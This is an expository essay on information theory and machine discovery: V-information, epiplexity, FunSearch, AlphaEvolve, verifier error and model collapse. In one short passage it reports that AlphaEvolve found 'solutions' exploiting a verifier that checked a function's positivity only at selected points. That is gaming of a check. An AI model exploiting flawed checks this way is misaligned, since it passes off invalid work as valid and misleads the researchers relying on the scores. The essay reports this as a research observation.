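Researchers can estimate V-information by training one model to predict Y from X and another to predict Y without X, then comparing their penalties. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, did this with listings on the online marketplace Etsy and found that those written after ChatGPT's release carried 0.143 bits more usable information about whether an AI shopping agent would select a product. They also compute the gain in individual cases, and this gain can be negative. In the small-primes example, 341 = 11 × 31 also ends in 1, which lowers the last-digit predictor's probability for 11 from 9.5% to 8%.

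Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that training a large model may not find the best predictor in its family. This exposes a gap in the theory, because the definition of V-information uses the best predictor whether or not anybody knows what it is. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a quantum algorithm, discovered by an AI, for mathematical problems that underlie some of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The algorithm is too slow to be practical, but it is far faster than cryptographers had thought possible. If the family V contains all quantum programs that run within its time limit, messages encrypted this way contained usable information before anybody knew how to use it. V-information therefore measures how much a family of predictors could extract, but not the work of finding the right predictor.

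### Reasoners who are still learning

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, include part of that work. They consider an agent that starts with beliefs about how X and Y are related and updates them on a dataset d of N examples. Its Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(X → Y | d) = H_θ(Y | d) − H_θ(Y | X, d),

where each H_θ is the average penalty for the agent's current predictions, and θ stands for whatever the agent is still uncertain about. Unlike V-information, this quantity can be negative, because an agent with wrong beliefs may predict worse after seeing X than before. As the dataset grows, it approaches the true mutual information if the agent's beliefs allow for the true relationship, and V-information if they do not, provided that some technical conditions hold.

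Pimentel and Cotterell prove that processing can increase this quantity, using their example of subtracting the true mean from the data. X is a random count whose true mean is θ, and Y is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(X−θ)) and otherwise 0. The agent knows this formula but not the mean. Suppose the mean is 5, the count is 7, and the agent's data leave means of 5 and 9 equally likely. The probability that Y is 1 is 88% if the mean is 5 and 12% if it is 9, so the agent averages the two and answers 50%. If someone then subtracts the true mean from the count and gives the agent the result, 2, the agent can answer 88% without knowing the mean. For a reasoner who knows the mean, the subtraction changes nothing, because adding 5 would undo it.

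They also measured the effect on real data, by training small neural networks to label the grammar of sentences in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. The networks received words in several numerical forms, some produced by language models such as BERT and one that gave each word its own fixed list of random numbers. Random lists still identify the words, so they carry as much mutual information about grammar as other forms that represent each word by a fixed list. On English parts of speech, the networks given random lists eventually caught up with those given lists learned from text, but they needed far more examples. With very few examples, networks given the BERT-like forms predicted English sentence structure worse than networks given no input, because they fitted chance patterns in the small dataset. The usefulness of a form therefore depends partly on how much the learner has already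 learned.

### Does the information enter with the processing function?

lydianottingham defends the data processing inequality. She objects to the mean-subtraction example because the information came in with the function, and she extends this objection to processing in general. She argues that every such function must be learned, probably from far more data than it is later applied to, and that both sets of equations leave out what is needed to learn it. She thinks learning the function is the hardest and most interesting part of the task, but says she has no training in the field and is very uncertain.

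The argument succeeds against the numerical version of that example, where whoever did the subtraction supplied exactly 1 bit, namely that the mean was 5 and not 9. It also succeeds against BERT, whose numerical representations of a sentence are useful because they contain information from the very large amount of text its developers trained it on, as well as from the sentence itself.

Lydianottingham objects that decrypting a message by trying every possible key produces many strings of gibberish, and that recognising the plain text among them takes outside knowledge of the language. That is true of many ciphers with a secret key, but in Xu and colleagues' example the attacker knows the public key. A toy version of RSA might use the public numbers 2021 and 5. To encrypt a number below 2021, the sender raises it to the fifth power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2021. An attacker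 who discovers that 2021 = 43 × 47 can calculate 42 × 46 = 1,932 and look for a number that, multiplied by 5, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,932. One such number is 773. Raising the encrypted number to the power 773 and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 2021 recovers the original. Only one original is possible, so the attacker doesn't have to pick it out from gibberish.

The attacker does need a method of factoring, which lydianottingham would count as procedural knowledge. The simplest is trial division, which divides the product by 2, 3, 4 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. For 2021 this takes 42 divisions and stops at 43. The program is a few lines long and works for every product of two primes. A programmer could write it before anyone chose the primes, so it can't contain information about which primes were chosen. Even if we count the whole program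 as an input and generously assume it is 10,000 bits, it could eventually extract more than 400,000 bits about the smaller factors of a thousand 270-digit products. Most of those bits must have been in the products already, and the computation made them usable.

Finding such a program doesn't require data about the world either. A systematic search through all short programs would eventually reach it, and multiplication would show that its answers were right. Hall's *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* describes how easy the checking is. In September 2026 an engineer named Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number and announced that it divides RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a factoring challenge published in 1991. Anybody could confirm this with a single division. The post set a factoring record, even though it contained no information for a reasoner with unlimited computing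 power, who could have worked out the 130 digits from RSA-260 itself.

A useful test is whether the function would work equally well if facts about the world were different. Trial division passes this test, but subtracting 5 from every count fails because it works only where the mean is 5. Many functions that scientists use fall between these two because they combine general mathematics with constants, categories and rules of thumb taken from observation. For these functions, lydianottingham is right that an honest account must include the data behind them.

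Her argument also bears on who deserves credit for the function. Trial division would need more than 10¹³⁴ steps to factor the number that Weis published, so Weis needed a much better method. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 processor-years. This is good evidence that computation makes information usable, but poor evidence that a model can devise the computation, because people had worked out the method long before. Work by Google DeepMind comes closer to showing that a model can do this. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents worked with cryptographers and found two ways to make attacks on an older form of RSA cheaper, so in that case they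 helped to improve the processing function itself.

### Reasoning during inference

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word or part of a word it produces. If it could do the whole calculation in one step, writing out its reasoning before answering would add no usable information. If it could not, the written reasoning can increase the information it can use in the final step, just as factoring did for the last-digit predictors. The weights stay fixed and no new observation arrives, so the data processing inequality still holds, and the reasoning adds no information about the world in Shannon's sense. It can still give the model, or a human reader with limited time, information they could not have used before.

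The amount of usable information that computation can add is limited. If X is independent of Y, V-information is zero for every family, and processing X alone cannot change that. More generally, usable information cannot exceed mutual information as long as the family includes a predictor that gives each value of Y its overall frequency.

The theory guarantees very little about how any actual model performs below the ceiling. It shows that useful reasoning can exist, but a particular model may never find it, and a wrong step can destroy usable information as easily as a right step creates it. The reasoning may also require more computation than is available. Factoring the number 2021 takes a moment's arithmetic, but factoring a 270-digit product took 30 processor-years, and Ivezic (2026) judges in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that ordinary computers still cannot factor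 RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number. An unsolved research problem has no digit count to indicate its difficulty, so usually nobody can tell in advance how much computation would solve it.

V-information also fits some kinds of discovery badly. It averages over many cases, so it works for factoring in general but not for a single conjecture. If the conjecture is true, a predictor that always answers "true" has no penalty, so V-information would show no gain from a proof. The definition also requires someone to specify Y in advance. In the factoring example, the question was given and only the answer was missing, but a new concept often changes which questions people think to ask. Epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with a fixed computing budget can learn from data, does not require a question chosen in advance.

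## Can a model learn more than the process that generated its data contains?

A short program could play chess perfectly using only the rules, which fit into a few hundred bytes. It would use minimax, a method that follows every possible line of play to the end of the game and works backwards. No computer could finish this calculation, because the time it takes grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, reaches superhuman strength with a feasible amount of computing, but its neural network contains tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues argue that an observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rules, while one with limited power has to learn openings, tactics and the relative values of the pieces. In January 2026 they proposed epiplexity to measure this kind of knowledge.

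### The best program within a time limit

The definition builds on an older principle for choosing between explanations, called minimum description length. Suppose you want to send someone a dataset in as few bits as possible. You can first send a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and then send a code that identifies the actual one. A dataset x with probability P(x) needs about log₂ 1/P(x) bits, so likely datasets get short codes. Finzi and colleagues add a time limit T. Within T steps, the program must be able to calculate the probability of any dataset and to generate random datasets with those probabilities. The best program is

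P* = the program P within the limit that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the datasets X that the source might produce. The two parts of this minimum are the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Here is an invented example, in which a source produces datasets of a million bits and only four programs are available.

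| What the program does | Its length in bits | Bits needed for the data | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | Seconds |
| Uses the main patterns | 20,000 | 700,000 | 720,000 | Hours |
| Uses the main patterns and many rare ones | 300,000 | 450,000 | 750,000 | Hours |
| Simulates the source exactly | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | Centuries |

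With a limit of one day, the second program is best, so the epiplexity is 20,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 700,000 bits. The third program predicts better, but its rare patterns take 280,000 bits to describe and save only 250,000. With a limit of a thousand years, the simulation is best, and the epiplexity falls to 500 bits. Epiplexity therefore depends on the observer's time limit as well as on the data. Coin tosses and simple repeating patterns have low epiplexity for every observer, because coin tosses contain nothing to learn and a very short program describes the repeating patterns.

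This definition counts the length of the predictor, which V-information does not, so any knowledge built into the predictor adds to the total. But both definitions use the best program, even if nobody can find it. If there is an undiscovered short, fast program that plays strong chess, the epiplexity of AlphaZero's games is lower than anyone can currently show.

### Randomness from a short seed

A pseudorandom generator G stretches a seed of k random bits into n bits that no polynomial-time test can reliably tell from coin tosses. The output's Shannon entropy is still at most k bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a polynomial-time observer the entropy rises by nearly n − k bits:

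H_Poly(G(U_k)) − H_Poly(U_k) > n − k − nε(k) − c.

U_k is the random seed, c is a constant, and ε(k) is the largest advantage that any polynomial-time test has in spotting the generator's output, which is negligible for a good generator. If the generator stretches 256 bits into a million, its output looks to the observer like almost a million bits of randomness.

To see why, suppose a fast program usually encoded the output in 100 bits fewer than n. At most one string in 2¹⁰⁰ can have a code that short, so coin tosses would almost never produce such a string. Checking the code's length would then distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out.

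This shows that a deterministic calculation can increase information for a limited observer, but all of the increase is noise. A program that treats every bit as a coin toss needs only about n bits in total. Since the time-bounded entropy already takes up nearly all of them, the best program can have only a roughly constant length:

S_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε(k).

The theorem is therefore no help to someone who wants to show that computation produces insights.

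Finzi and colleagues prove much less about structure. They show that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. For a trillion bits of data, log₂ n is only about 40, whereas AlphaZero's network takes up megabytes. The proof uses a counting argument to show that such sources exist, but it doesn't identify one. It also builds a secret key into the generating program, and the key's length grows in proportion to n. So the proof doesn't show that an observer learns more than the generating program contains. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

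### The assumption behind the proofs

These theorems assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no polynomial-time program can reliably reverse. Cryptographers build pseudorandom generators from them. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP.

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the refutation, a machine-checked proof, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In a running time of 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables n. Such a running time can still eventually exceed every fixed power of n, as 2^√n does.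 One-way functions only have to resist polynomial-time attacks, so the refutation doesn't overturn the theorems.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does rule out some stronger assumptions. Reversing a function amounts to solving a 3-SAT puzzle with roughly one variable for each elementary step in computing the function. If the number of steps is proportional to the length of the input, the new algorithms can reverse the function in less than exponential time, but if it grows with the square of the length, they may be no faster than trying every input. The refutation is also a reason for some caution about one-way functions, because researchers had relied on the hypothesis without a proof, as they do with one-way functions. A proof that P = NP would rule out one-way functions entirely.

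Finzi and colleagues suspect that smaller gaps in computing power, such as the gap between quadratic time and higher-degree polynomial time, also matter for machine learning. Their experiments measure what particular networks learn and don't depend on whether one-way functions exist.

### Three rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues ran three of the 256 possible rules on rows of 64 cells for 48 steps, and trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the final row from the first. They estimated epiplexity and time-bounded entropy for 100 million tokens of final rows.

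| Rule | New value of a cell | Apparent randomness | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Little | Little |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Maximal | None |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | Much |

The networks soon learned to predict the final row under rule 15, because the 48 flips cancel out and the final row is just the first row shifted by 48 cells. They made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, their predictions kept improving with training, because the rule produces patterns that move along the row and collide in regular ways.

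In Shannon's theory the three cases are the same, because the first row always determines the last. The three generating programs are also almost identical and do the same amount of work, so we can't tell from a program's length or running time whether its output will contain anything to learn. Finzi and colleagues advise people who make synthetic training data to avoid transformations that are easy to reverse, such as rule 15. That is not enough, because rule 30's output is hard to reverse and the networks learned nothing from it.

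### The same chess games in two orders

In Shannon's theory, the total information in two quantities is the same whichever one you learn first. For a limited observer the order can matter. Let X be random and let Y = f(X), where f is a one-way function that pairs every input with a different output of the same length. Finzi and colleagues prove that

H_Poly(X|Y) + H_Poly(Y) > H_Poly(Y|X) + H_Poly(X),

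by a margin that eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. Going from X to Y is easy, while going back from Y to X involves guessing.

This theorem concerns apparent randomness, so they used chess to test whether order also affects structure. They trained transformers with between 1 million and 160 million parameters on Lichess games. One version of the data gave each game's moves followed by the final position, and the other gave the final position first. Anyone who follows the moves can work out the final position, but inferring the moves from the position is much harder. Putting the position first raised both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, meaning the games were harder to predict but the networks learned more from them. With little computing power the difference disappeared, probably because the networks learned only surface patterns that both versions share.

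Finzi and colleagues then trained a 10-million-parameter version of each network on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The networks did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the one given positions first was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. This fits the idea that it had learned more about positions, but a gain on one of two tasks is weak evidence for a general link between epiplexity and performance.

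### Learning what the author never had to work out

A model trained to predict data may have to learn something that the process that produced the data didn't use, though people often assume it can at best match that process. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name near the end of a detective story, a reader has to solve the case from the clues, but the author may have chosen the murderer first and then invented the clues, without solving anything.

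In a numerical version of this, a program draws a random table giving, for each of eight symbols, the chance that each symbol comes next, and uses it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. A network is given a copy of the table with some rows missing, followed by the sequence. It can look up the probabilities in the rows it has, but it has to estimate the missing ones by counting what has followed those symbols so far. When only some rows were missing, the network predicted about as well as the two strategies together allow, and its epiplexity was higher than when all or none were missing. The program never estimates anything, so the network learned a method that the program didn't contain.

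A harder version used four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells. The computing power needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as expected if the network was learning to test every possibility. Epiplexity also grew. Finzi and colleagues think there is no general limit on how much larger the best predictor can be than the program that generated the data, but they haven't proved it.

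These experiments show that a model can learn methods that the process behind its data never used, although this doesn't increase the information, in Shannon's sense, that the data carry about the world. The same could happen with human writing, because people often report results without the reasoning that would let a reader predict them. A model that learned to predict such results would have learned to do something that its corpus doesn't demonstrate. But people may already know a method that is new to the model. The network learned to estimate probabilities by counting, which statisticians have long done.

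### Knowledge as a substitute for computation

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. Its rules cover only live and dead cells, but running it produces stable blocks, shapes that blink, and "gliders" that travel across the grid. An observer with enough computing power can predict a later grid by applying the rules step by step. An observer with less does better by learning to recognise the shapes, their speeds and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer program but much less calculation. Finzi and colleagues propose calling a process emergent if two observers with different amounts of computing power see about the same structure in a single step, but the one with less needs more and more additional structure to predict further ahead. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

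Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with 64 steps of rule 54. One kind of network predicted the final row directly, while another first wrote out every fourth row, much as a language model writes out its reasoning. At small and medium computing budgets, the direct network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose with the budget. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped sharply. They think the step-by-step network had learned to apply the rule itself and no longer needed knowledge of gliders and collisions.

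AlphaZero's knowledge of chess is comparable to knowledge of gliders. Openings and piece values are useful only because no player has enough compute to run minimax to the end of the game. Finzi and colleagues argue for this interpretation but have not measured AlphaZero's epiplexity.

The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* applies the same reasoning to mathematics. A short program could find every theorem that the proof checker Lean accepts by trying all possible texts, so the set of all theorems contains little structure for an observer with unlimited time. An observer with limited time would probably do better with a longer program that stores ideas useful in many proofs. This plausibly explains what mathematical concepts are for, but the post gives no measurements to support it.

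### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search all possible programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method uses the loss, the average number of bits a network needs to encode each token. Suppose that training covers five stages of a million tokens each, with losses of 8, 5, 4, 3.5 and 3.5 bits. The first three stages are above the final loss by 4.5, 1.5 and 0.5 bits per token, so the estimate is 6.5 million bits. On a graph this is the area between the loss curve and its final level:

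|P| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)).

Z_i is the i-th batch of data, P_i is the network just before it trains on that batch, and P_M is the final network. The first terms add up to the number of bits needed to send the data and the final network together, because a receiver who starts with the same initial network can decode each batch, train on it and end up with the same final network. The second terms add up to the number of bits needed to send the data to someone who already has the final network. The difference should be the number of bits needed to send the final network alone.

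This estimate is heuristic for two reasons. Each of the two code lengths may be longer than necessary, so their difference could be too high or too low. The argument also suggests that a program of about this length exists, but doesn't show that it would run within the time limit.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a more rigorous method. A "student" network generates possible training examples from a known random seed, and a "teacher" network, which usually learns from real data, selects among them. The receiver can generate the same examples, so the sender only has to transmit which ones the teacher selected. This takes very few bits when the two networks' predictions nearly match. The selections form an actual description of the student with a known running time. Finzi and colleagues found that the loss-curve estimate was typically several times larger than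 the one from this method, but the two methods usually ranked datasets similarly.

Qiu and colleagues used the new method to compare datasets of 5 billion tokens. Random strings and simple repetitions contained little structure, images substantially more, and text the most. The method still has gaps. It describes the student but not the teacher, and its total never falls, even if the network later forgets something.

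Finzi and colleagues also estimated epiplexity for datasets too large for their own experiments. For very large networks, their loss-curve formula is

S = (β / (1 − β)) · D₀^β · D^(1−β),

where D is the number of tokens in the dataset, and D₀ and β describe how quickly the loss falls with more training data. With the constants they use, a trillion tokens of text contain about 11 gigabytes of structure, and a trillion tokens of small images about 0.6 gigabytes. Because the formula uses the loss-curve method, these figures are probably too high, but the ratio suggests why training on text has produced more general abilities than training on images.

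### Does more structure make a more capable model?

Finzi and colleagues expect data with high epiplexity to help models with unfamiliar tasks, because a model can reuse the structure it has learned, but they say this isn't guaranteed for any particular task. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) called the hypothesis "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. To test it, they trained separate models on five types of text. They found a correlation of 0.88 between a text type's epiplexity and the model's average score on seven tests, though five points are too few for a reliable estimate. They also wrote a program that chooses training data to increase epiplexity as fast as possible. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy on ten tests to 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best existing method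 and 42.2% with no selection.

*PRECOCIAL* (2026) reports a similar result for models that train on data from small programs before they train on text. Models generally predicted Wikipedia text better when the programs' data had higher epiplexity, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and prediction error. But epiplexity ranked candidates poorly within a single search for better programs. In two of three searches, a program from an intermediate round had higher epiplexity than the final program, although the final one led to better predictions.

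*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) criticises a formula that other researchers use to approximate epiplexity when training image networks. The paper constructs two representations of the same images that receive identical scores, even though a simple classifier can sort the images perfectly with one and can only guess with the other. In the paper's experiments, the network with the most predictable representations was less than half as accurate at naming images as the network with the most varied representations. The counterexample applies to the formula and not to epiplexity itself, but any measure that only counts bits of structure does not show whether those bits are useful for a given task.

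### Relevant, new and true

Epiplexity is defined without choosing a question in advance, so it doesn't measure whether a pattern is relevant to one. In *Financial Epiplexity*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) instead measures how much a model improves predictions of a chosen target, such as future returns, after subtracting the model's description length. Patterns in market data that are unrelated to the target therefore don't count.

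The basic measure also doesn't distinguish new knowledge from old. AlphaZero's network could contain openings that people have played for centuries and ideas that no grandmaster has had, and both would add to the total. Finzi and colleagues do define a conditional version, which measures the structure that remains for an observer who already has some other text or model. In principle, that text could be the whole scientific literature, so the measure would capture only structure that the literature doesn't make easy to obtain. Nobody has measured this. The result would also depend on the observer's computing power. Noguer i Alonso points out that epiplexity can collapse once a learner receives the code that generated the data, but only if the learner has enough computing power to run it.

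Finally, learned structure can be false. An encyclopaedia of an imaginary planet, with a consistent geography and history, could teach a network as much structure as an encyclopaedia of Earth. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore distinguishes the length of the best description from the mutual information between a learner's internal state and its actual environment. Estimating the mutual information requires access to the environment. AlphaZero had this access because the rules of chess determine who has won, and misjudging a position could make it lose. A network that only predicts a corpus gets no such correction, and if the corpus's writers share a mistake, learning that mistake improves the network's predictions.

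## How do search and checking get a model beyond its first guesses?

A verifier is anything that checks whether a proposed answer is right, such as a proof checker, a test suite or an experiment. It can correct a language model much as the rules of chess corrected AlphaZero. In most discoveries by machine, a model generates many candidates, a verifier checks them, and a program keeps the best. The model then builds on these in the next round, or developers train it on them so that it produces similar candidates more often.

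### How FunSearch found a larger cap set

FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that found a record cap set, ran this loop without changing its language model's weights. In eight dimensions, each point is a list of eight digits that can be 0, 1 or 2, and the task is to choose as many points as possible with no three in a line. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) estimated that there are about 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to try. They wrote a short program that adds points one at a time, always taking the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. The result is always a valid cap set, and its score is the number of points. The language model only had to write the function that gives each point its priority.

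In each round, FunSearch put two of its better functions into a prompt, labelled "v0" and "v1" in order of score, followed by an empty "v2" for the model to fill in. It ran the new function, discarded programs that failed or took too long, and stored the rest. It kept several separate populations of programs. Every four hours, it emptied the worse half of the populations and restarted each with the best program from a surviving one, so that the search wouldn't get stuck on one idea.

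The starting function gave every point the same priority. The search eventually produced a function that builds the record 512-point set, but only four of 140 runs succeeded.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* tests which parts of the system mattered on the related problem of finding "admissible sets", which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. The full system found a complete set in two of five runs. When the model saw only the initial prompt and not its own earlier successes, it found none. When random code edits replaced the language model, the search levelled off well short of a complete set, even after more than 50 million programs. Five runs are too few to compare similar versions of the system, but random editing clearly failed. The model's knowledge of how people write code greatly reduced the searching needed.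 An experiment with about two million programs cost an estimated $800 to $1,400.

People supplied one important step. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the code for an admissible set, they noticed that it treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, a much smaller space. This raised the proven lower limit on how fast cap sets grow with each added dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The best upper limit is 2.756, which still leaves a large gap. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought the model used little context about the problem and was mainly a source of varied, working programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

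### Twenty bits from a million candidates

Suppose a model gives a right answer with probability p. If a verifier removes every wrong answer, the right ones keep their relative probabilities but now add up to 1. The usual measure of how far this new distribution is from the old one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D = log₂(1/p).

If one candidate in a million is right, selecting it supplies 19.9 bits that the model's first guess lacked.

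The number of candidates needed to gain these bits depends on whether the verifier can detect partial progress. Selecting b bits at once takes about 2^b candidates on average. If the problem divides into m equal stages and the verifier can detect when each is complete, the search takes only m × 2^(b/m) candidates.

| Stages | Bits selected in each | Candidates needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
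| 2 | 10 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 5 | 128 |

This is why building on the best candidates so far helps so much, and why FunSearch did badly without its earlier successes. It also explains why Romera-Paredes and colleagues wanted a score that rises gradually. They considered theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because they didn't know how to score a partial proof.

When the verifier is a program, the gain is purely computational. The definition of a cap set already determines which sets are valid, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the search. The 20 bits measure how much information the search has made usable for reasoners with limited computing power.

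When the verifier is an experiment, its result comes from the world and raises the ceiling that the data processing inequality sets. But waiting for a rare success is a slow way to learn. A test that succeeds with probability p provides, on average,

h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits. For a one-in-a-million success this is about 0.00002 bits, because the experimenter almost always gets the expected failure. A test with an even chance of success provides a full bit, so twenty well-designed tests could in principle single out one possibility in a million. A million runs of a short program are cheap, but few laboratories can afford a million experiments. A model that works in a laboratory therefore has to choose its tests well.

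### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the same loop with stronger models. It can rewrite whole files of code, and it needs thousands of samples from a model where FunSearch needed millions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses AlphaEvolve to write programs that search for a mathematical object instead of constructing it directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow, compute-heavy call to the model can then start a search that goes through millions of candidates with little compute.

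AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that, on more than 50 other open problems, the system rediscovered the best known solution in about 75% of cases and found a better one in 20%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool in designing the company's AI chips.

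An experiment by Georgiev and colleagues shows how much a hint of very few bits can matter. They asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. For certain grids of q × q points, mathematicians already knew of sets that leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out about q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. The researchers then told it that a set of the better size existed, but not how to build one. It improved immediately and eventually matched the known size in several different ways.

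Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the prompt. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. An account of what AlphaEvolve contributes has to count the experts' work as one of the system's inputs.

Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach but needed the right combination of standard ideas. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that require new, deep insights. Even so, its constructions led one of them, the mathematician Terence Tao, to write two further papers. For another construction, the AI system Deep Think found a proof, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated it into a form a computer could check.

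The loop also exploits flaws in the verifier. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes required a function to be positive everywhere but checked it only at selected points, and AlphaEvolve found "solutions" that exploited the gaps. Because the search covers many candidates, it is good at finding rare errors in the scoring as well as rare successes.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers supplies fewer bits. The odds that an accepted answer is right are

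odds after checking = odds before checking × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted).

Suppose one candidate in a million is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in a thousand. Out of a million candidates, it will accept the right one and about a thousand wrong ones. Identifying the right answer takes about 20 bits of information. The verifier supplies about 10 of them, and someone else has to supply the rest.

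Checking its own work can help a model because checking is often easier than generating. For example, it is easier to check the factors of a large number than to find them, and easier to get a pun than to make one up. Researchers call this the generator–verifier gap. Without it, self-checking doesn't help. If a model accepts its right and wrong answers equally often, an accepted answer is no more likely to be right than an unchecked one, however many candidates the model generates.

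More often, a model can recognise some of its mistakes but not others. For example, a model might get 20% of its answers right, make slips that it notices on rereading in another 40%, and get the remaining 40% wrong because of a misconception that also affects its judgement. If it discards the answers with slips and trains on the rest, it will then be right a third of the time. But all its remaining mistakes look right to it, so a second round changes nothing. To improve further, it needs a check that doesn't share the misconception, such as a proof checker, an experiment, an informed person or a more careful method of its own.

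### Training on generated data

When developers train a model on its own selected answers, they store the results of the search in its weights, so the next search starts with a better model. dblalock, the newsletter writer who was puzzled that training on a model's output helps, found some cases easy to explain. If GPT-4 writes the training data for a weaker model, the weaker model gains information from GPT-4's much larger training corpus. dblalock explains the other cases by filtering. If a model's output contains everything good data would, mixed with a lot of rubbish, a good enough filter can recover the good data. Statisticians call this rejection sampling.

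Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 10 of 100 attempts. Training it on all 100 would mostly teach it to keep failing. Developers can instead run the programs and train it only on the 10 that work, in which case the selection adds about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) of information per example. One of dblalock's examples is *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, in which a model solved many more puzzles when it was trained only on solutions that worked.

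The filter may also add information of its own. A reader of dblalock's post pointed out that *Impossible Distillation*, another of the examples, filtered its data with two other models, each trained on its own corpus. He expected the gains to shrink once the new model had absorbed the information from the filters.

Without filtering, repeated training on generated data can make a model worse, which researchers call model collapse. dblalock cites *The Curse of Recursion*, which found in theory and in practice that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of the original data. For example, suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned the frequencies in its training data exactly writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If none does and the next model trains only on those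 documents, neither it nor any later model can recover the fact.

| Generations of training on generated documents | Chance that the fact has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

If developers keep the original documents and add the generated ones, the fact can't disappear, although it may become a smaller share of the total. If they instead replace 100 of the 1,000 documents in each generation with newly collected real ones, a lost fact has about a 10% chance of returning each time.

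Filtering can remove errors, but it can't restore something the model never writes. If rare material has become less common without disappearing, developers can correct the proportions. For example, if a type of document should make up 1% of the data but makes up only 0.1% of what the model writes, they can restore the balance by keeping every document of that type and about a tenth of the others. To do this, they need to know the right proportion.

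### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the most common way to build search and checking into training. A model writes several answers to a problem that has a known solution or a test, a program checks them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably.

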